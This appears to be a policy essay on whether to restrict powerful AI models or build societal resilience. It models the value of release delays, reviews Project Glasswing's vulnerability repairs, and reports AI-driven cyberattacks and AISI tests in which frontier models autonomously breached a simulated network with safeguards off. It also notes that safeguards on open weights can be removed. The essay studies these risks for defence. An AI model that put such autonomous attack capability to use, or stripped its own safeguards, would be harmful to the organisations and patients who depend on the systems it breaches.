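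In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit how many people or organizations can obtain powerful AI, such as licenses, export controls and bans on open weights. They expect enforcement to become harsher as training gets cheaper. They also think that concentrating AI in a few companies creates single points of failure. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in one dominant AI model could likewise expose every product built on it.

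In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time. They estimate that nonproliferation gains a few months at most and conclude that governments should urgently invest in resilience. Their position is close to Toner's, and the remaining disagreements are partly about facts.

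One factual dispute is whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan think it usually does, because defenders can examine their own systems more deeply than an outsider can. They point to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and they became mainly a tool for defense. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is more cautious, and warned in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. One likely reason is that a criminal loses little when an attack fails, while an automated repair that crashes a hospital's records could hurt patients.

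Another is how fast organizations adapt, and here Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism fits badly with their own theory. They argue that organizations take up new technology slowly, but they accept that an attacker can skip that process. Hospitals and power companies can't, so if the theory is right, many defenders will be slower than attackers. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues instead that advanced AI will not be slow to spread through the economy. If so, defenders may adapt faster, but new dangers will probably arrive faster too.

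Better evidence could settle these questions but not the dispute about values. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A license burdens a developer who has harmed nobody in order to stop a criminal who might harm someone. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider concentrated power dangerous in itself, so they cautiously favor open releases, though they admit that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Someone could accept all their facts and still want the license, because the possible victims of an attack also have a claim to protection. Anyone who would still oppose a restriction that clearly gave defenders two years they would use well is objecting because of their values.

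None of this settles what to do about an AI that escapes human control. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe from such an AI speculative and expect the same defenses to help against it. Toner excludes it from her argument because people have no experience adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

### How much protection delay gives

Suppose a company finishes a model that is very good at finding software flaws. It gives defenders the model *h* months before releasing a version with safeguards to the public. An open-weight model with the same skill appears *L* months after that release. If defenders need *T* months to fix all the flaws of a certain kind, working at a steady pace, the share they have fixed by then is:

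share fixed = min(1, (h + L) / T)

With a two-month head start and a six-month lag, defenders have eight months. The table shows how much they fix in that time and in three variations of this scenario.

| Time needed to fix the flaws | Eight months | Criminals defeat the safeguards on release day (two months) | The open model arrives a month later (nine months) | A three-month ban also covers defenders (five months) |
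|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months | 100% | 33% | 100% | 83% |
| 24 months | 33% | 8% | 38% | 21% |

Defenders finish repairs that take one month before the public release, so further delay adds nothing. For repairs that take six months, the benefit of delay depends heavily on whether the closed model's safeguards hold. For repairs that take 24 months, each extra month of delay raises the share of flaws repaired by about four percentage points, but most flaws are still open when the delay ends.

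A ban does harm if defenders need the model for repairs and foreign developers keep working on their own. The June order did this on a small scale when it cut off organizations that were using Mythos 5 to repair software. If defenders don't start repairs, delay achieves nothing and the fifth premise is correct, because the restriction ends with every flaw still open.

Withholding a model from the public for longer does not always lengthen the eight-month lag. If open-weight developers work independently, they reach the capability on the same date whenever the company releases its model, so a later release shortens the lag. The extra time then protects only against people who would have defeated the closed model's safeguards. If the open developers rely on distilling the company's model, however, a later release delays them too.

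The formula overstates the value of partial repairs, because an intruder needs only one way in. If a network has three weaknesses and defenders have a one-in-three chance of having fixed each, the chance that they have fixed all three is about 4 percent. But the formula also omits the benefit of postponing attacks that still happen. A hospital that criminals attack in August instead of February has had six more months of normal service.

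A regulator using this model would also need to know *T*, which varies widely between organizations. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure how resilient a society is to AI risks, which could help regulators judge where repairs will be slow.

### Project Glasswing

The best-documented head start so far is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 7 April. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to companies and groups responsible for widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. About 50 partners had access at first, and Anthropic added about 150 organizations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Everyone else had to use weaker models or wait for their suppliers to send fixes.

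The partners found flaws quickly. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which produced 6,202 reports of serious flaws. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these reports and found that 91 percent described real flaws and 62 percent serious ones.

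Repairs were much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had fixed 75, or 14 percent. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, but that average may leave out flaws that haven't been fixed yet. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic expected its scan to find nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code, which would take more than three years to fix even at 100 a month.

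Companies that repaired their own code did far better, fixing more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. This suggests that open-source software mainly lacked people with the time and authority to change the code. Paying maintainers might protect the public more than another month of restricted access would.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) distrusts the whole account. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he calls the data "fishy" and objects that Anthropic won't release details. Anthropic explains that security researchers customarily keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days so that people can fix it first. This is a good reason for secrecy in May, but a weaker one after the 90 days. Schneier also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, the head start was worth less than it seemed, because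 attackers could have found the same flaws with models they already had.

By autumn, repairs had sped up. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Richard Horne, the NCSC's head, said in November that large technology suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Glasswing doesn't account for all of the speedup, since public models also find many flaws. Still, defenders clearly used some of the five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the arrival of an open-weight model that could build complete attacks.

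### Attacks on old weaknesses

On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers take software designed to test a network's defenses and run it with cheap open models, or with closed models they access through illegal resellers. Artex, the most prominent of these tools, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission.

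The rise began at about the time open-weight models reached the level of Mythos Preview, but the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) found that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no ability they would otherwise have lacked. It suggests that AI mainly made the attacks quicker, cheaper and more persistent.

Holding back the next frontier model would do little about such attacks. Organizations could have fixed many of these weaknesses long ago, and the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames years of buying "tech on the cheap". A law that required hospitals and utilities to install security updates within a set time would probably achieve more. The illegal resellers show that keeping a model closed protects people only if the developer knows who its customers are.

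Attackers can also exploit a flaw after developers have fixed it, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the weakness was. Open models can already do much of this work, as GLM-5.3 did with Mozilla's published fixes. Anthropic warns that fixes often take a long time to reach most users, and that models like Mythos make it quicker and cheaper to attack in the meantime. A license for the next frontier model would not delay these attacks, but faster updates would leave less time for them.

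### When open models might match GPT-6 Astra

Careful organizations also have reason to worry. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had broken into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help. AISI had planted a way into its earlier networks, but it planted none in Zero Energy, which followed many recommended security practices. These details come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

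| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI said the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI applies it, for example, to a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

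The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. OpenAI's customers use the model with its safeguards on, but users of an equally capable open-weight model could usually remove its safeguards.

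GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so at the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured in July, an open model would match it between January and April 2027. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so an open model would match it between mid-March and mid-June. These dates are extrapolations, and the lag may be different after such a large jump in skill.

Results on an easier test, The Last Ones, suggest that a first success could come early. In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete this simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had completed it in one of ten. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

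But Kimi K3 was still behind. On average it completed 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. An open model might therefore break into Zero Energy once in early 2027 but need months more to do it reliably.

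Suppose an organization starts work in early December and has three months before an open model matches GPT-6 Astra. By the formula, it can finish all of its one-month repairs, half of its six-month repairs and an eighth of its 24-month repairs. Replacing old equipment and redesigning a network often belong in the slowest group. A network's owner can make up for some of the unfinished repairs by watching for intruders, which nobody did at Zero Energy.

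### Why biology needs different priorities

Defenses against biological weapons take longer to build, partly because human bodies can't be updated the way software can. Toner suggests screening DNA orders, monitoring disease, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing drugs and vaccines that work against many viruses. Companies could adopt better screening within months, but new vaccines take much longer. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorized about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, a record, and manufacturers needed far longer to supply the world. Researchers have sought a universal flu vaccine for decades.

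If a defense takes five years to build, eight months is enough for about 13 percent of the work. Even that overstates the benefit, because a half-developed vaccine protects nobody. Governments therefore have to start before the dangerous capability exists, which makes early warnings especially valuable. One such warning came from an OpenAI document for its Deep Research system, quoted by Toner, which put the company's models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded in 2025 that the buffer had already begun. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested".

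A would-be bioterrorist faces obstacles that a hacker doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even with a chatbot's help, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. Governments can control some purchases of materials and equipment without restricting any AI model, so screening DNA orders should come first.

Controls on a model are less reliable once people have its weights. Developers can remove dangerous data before training an open-weight protein model. AISI reported in October that this works, but that further training by a user may undo it. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that when capable models run on local hardware, nobody can detect their misuse or enforce their safeguards.

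Restricting a model hurts defenders less in biology than in computer security, because few laboratories need a model that explains how to make a virus more dangerous, while thousands of companies need one that finds software flaws. A regulator could reasonably keep the most dangerous biological skills out of public models for years and give approved laboratories access. For hacking skills, a delay of weeks or a few months makes more sense, with early access for hospitals and small software firms as well as large companies, and money for repairs.

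Narayanan and Kapoor would object that information about biological weapons is already online and that the same defenses work whether or not a terrorist uses AI. They are right that governments should have built those defenses anyway. Until governments do, even a delay of several years might only postpone a catastrophe, so the fifth premise comes closest to being true in biology.
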